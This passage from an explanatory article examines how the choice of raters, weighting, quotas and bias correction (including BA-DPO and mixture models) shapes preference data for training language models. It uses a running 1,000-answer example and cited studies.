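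Separating the groups doesn't undo the routing, either. In the example with 1,000 answers, a perfect mixture model would find one group that prefers caution 80% of the time and another that does so 30% of the time. It would also learn the routing shares, 0.2 and 0.8, as the groups' weights, so its combined prediction would again be 40%. The developer can replace the weights with 0.5 and 0.5, but must first work out which set of scores belongs to which group, because the method doesn't label them. Shen and colleagues add a training penalty that pushes the weights towards equality. This keeps one set of scores from dominating, but it doesn't account for the groups' sizes in any population. They also suggest switching off sets of scores that reward harmful responses, which is sensible for safety but means deciding that some raters' preferences don't count.

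### Separating a rater's bias from the quality of a response

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, keep a single set of scores and give each rater one extra number. The developer names an attribute that shouldn't influence training, such as length. Rater k then judges each response by

perceived score = score + θ(k) × d

where d is 1 if the response has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and θ(k) is that rater's bias towards it. Training estimates the biases along with the language model, so that a vote for a long response by someone who always likes long responses teaches the model less.

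Ferrara and colleagues prove that the answers determine each rater's bias only relative to the other raters'. Adding the same amount to everyone's bias and subtracting it from the attribute's value leaves every predicted choice unchanged. The two groups in the running example show what this leaves open, if caution is the attribute and the responses are otherwise equally good:

| Assumption | Score for caution | A's bias | B's bias | Unbiased rater's preference for caution |
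|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is unbiased | 1.39 | 0 | −2.23 | 80% |
| The biases cancel out | 0.27 | 1.12 | −1.12 | 57% |
| B is unbiased | −0.85 | 2.23 | 0 | 30% |

Every row predicts the same answers from A and from B, so more data of the same kind won't distinguish between the rows, and the developer has to pick one. (The middle row gives 57% and not 55% because averaging scores differs from averaging percentages.) By default, BA-DPO keeps the attribute as common as it was in the starting model, but the developer can set a target rate instead. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice "a normative decision".

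Routing can leave even more undetermined. The proof requires all the raters to be linked by a chain of shared comparisons whose two responses differ in the attribute. Random assignment provides such a chain. But if nurses answer only medical comparisons and engineers only programming ones, each group has its own unknown offset, and nobody can tell which group is more biased. Giving both groups some of the same comparisons fixes this.

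In the first experiment, 60 simulated raters favoured responses signed with certain kinds of names. Ordinary DPO raised the share of woman-coded names from about 50% to 96%, and BA-DPO removed 89% to 95% of that shift. The experiment with human raters used MultiPref, with 227 raters and response length as the attribute. DPO made a small model's answers 96 tokens longer, and BA-DPO removed about half of that increase. A single bias value for all raters worked about as well as separate ones, since the finished model receives no information about who the raters were.

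That approach works for biases that nearly everyone shares, which reweighting groups can't fix, but it works much less well for differences in values. A preference for caution may be what the developer wanted to learn, and calling it a bias would discard people's opinions by definition. Even a preference for longer answers isn't always a bias, since some questions deserve them.

### Assigning tasks at random within quotas

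The developer can avoid many of these problems by controlling from the start who answers. It can set a quota for each group, such as 500 answers from A and 500 from B, and assign comparisons at random within each group. The answers then need no weights, and every comparison has a chance of reaching every kind of rater.

In the running example, matching the precision of 1,000 quota answers would take about 1,560 routed and weighted answers. At 50 cents each, those would cost about $781, so quotas are cheaper if a quota answer costs less than 78 cents. Quotas have a larger advantage if weighting would have left a bias within the groups, but they don't remove that bias automatically. If people can decline comparisons after reading them, the half-and-half quota from earlier is still 13 points off.

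The study by Petrova and colleagues gives an idea of the cost at scale, although it ranked models rather than training them. They recruited roughly equal numbers for each of 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics. Participants earned £9 an hour and took about 15 minutes, so paying 23,404 people cost around £53,000 before the platform's fees. They limited the study to two countries because of their budget and because they needed census data to weight the results. Participants chose their own topics, so the quotas didn't control what each group judged.

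Collecting the same number of answers from each group and weighting them afterwards is often better than collecting answers in proportion to population. With proportional quotas, a group that makes up 2% of the public would supply 20 of 1,000 answers, too few to learn much about it. If 200 of the 1,000 answers come from that group and are weighted down to 2%, the overall result is still about as precise as one from 830 randomly sampled answers.

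The more serious objection to random assignment is that it loses expertise, since it would send questions about drug doses to people who can't judge them. For such questions, the developer can draw raters at random from qualified physicians instead of the public, with quotas for specialty or country.

A developer can also favour some raters without excluding anyone. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) do this in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, where a language model rates politeness and offensiveness and people check some of its ratings. Their program asks more often for human ratings from groups whose ratings the model predicts badly, but every group keeps some chance of selection. Because the program sets these chances, it can weight each human rating by the exact inverse of its chance of selection.

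On politeness, raters aged 50 and over supplied 12 ratings on average instead of 9, and the error for that group fell from 13.6 to 11.2 points. The average error across all three age groups rose from 6.4 to 7.1 because the extra ratings replaced ratings from the other groups. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much weight each group should get. Mehrotra and colleagues avoid that decision by reporting a separate figure for each group, but a developer training one model for everybody has to make it.

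### Choosing the population

The same 1,000 answers, 200 from A and 800 from B, support different conclusions depending on whom the developer wants to represent:

| Target population | A's share | Weights for A and B | Prefer caution | Effective answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever answered | 20% | 1 and 1 | 40% | 1,000 |
| Hypothetical current users | 30% | 1.5 and 0.875 | 45% | 940 |
| Hypothetical public | 50% | 2.5 and 0.625 | 55% | 640 |
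| Hypothetical people most affected | 70% | 3.5 and 0.375 | 65% | 390 |

The arithmetic is correct in every row, but the developer can't determine from the answers which row to use. A developer who leaves the data unweighted has still chosen the first row.

Some methods make this choice where few people would look for it. Morandi and Viswanathan weight topics by traffic, so a user who sends a hundred messages counts a hundred times as much as one who sends a single message. Their software also dropped the test data that didn't fit any topic, about half of the total, which removed unusual requests from the target.

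*PLURAL* (2026), a dataset for aligning models with values around the world, is explicit about which traits it balances. It generates synthetic preferences from real survey respondents, sampled within each country to match that country's mix of sex, age and education. These traits were chosen partly because they explain differences in people's answers. That is a reasonable rule, though even a trait that weakly predicts answers can decide a close result. A global dataset also has to settle whether countries count equally or in proportion to their populations. If they count equally, a person in Iceland has thousands of times as much influence as a person in India.
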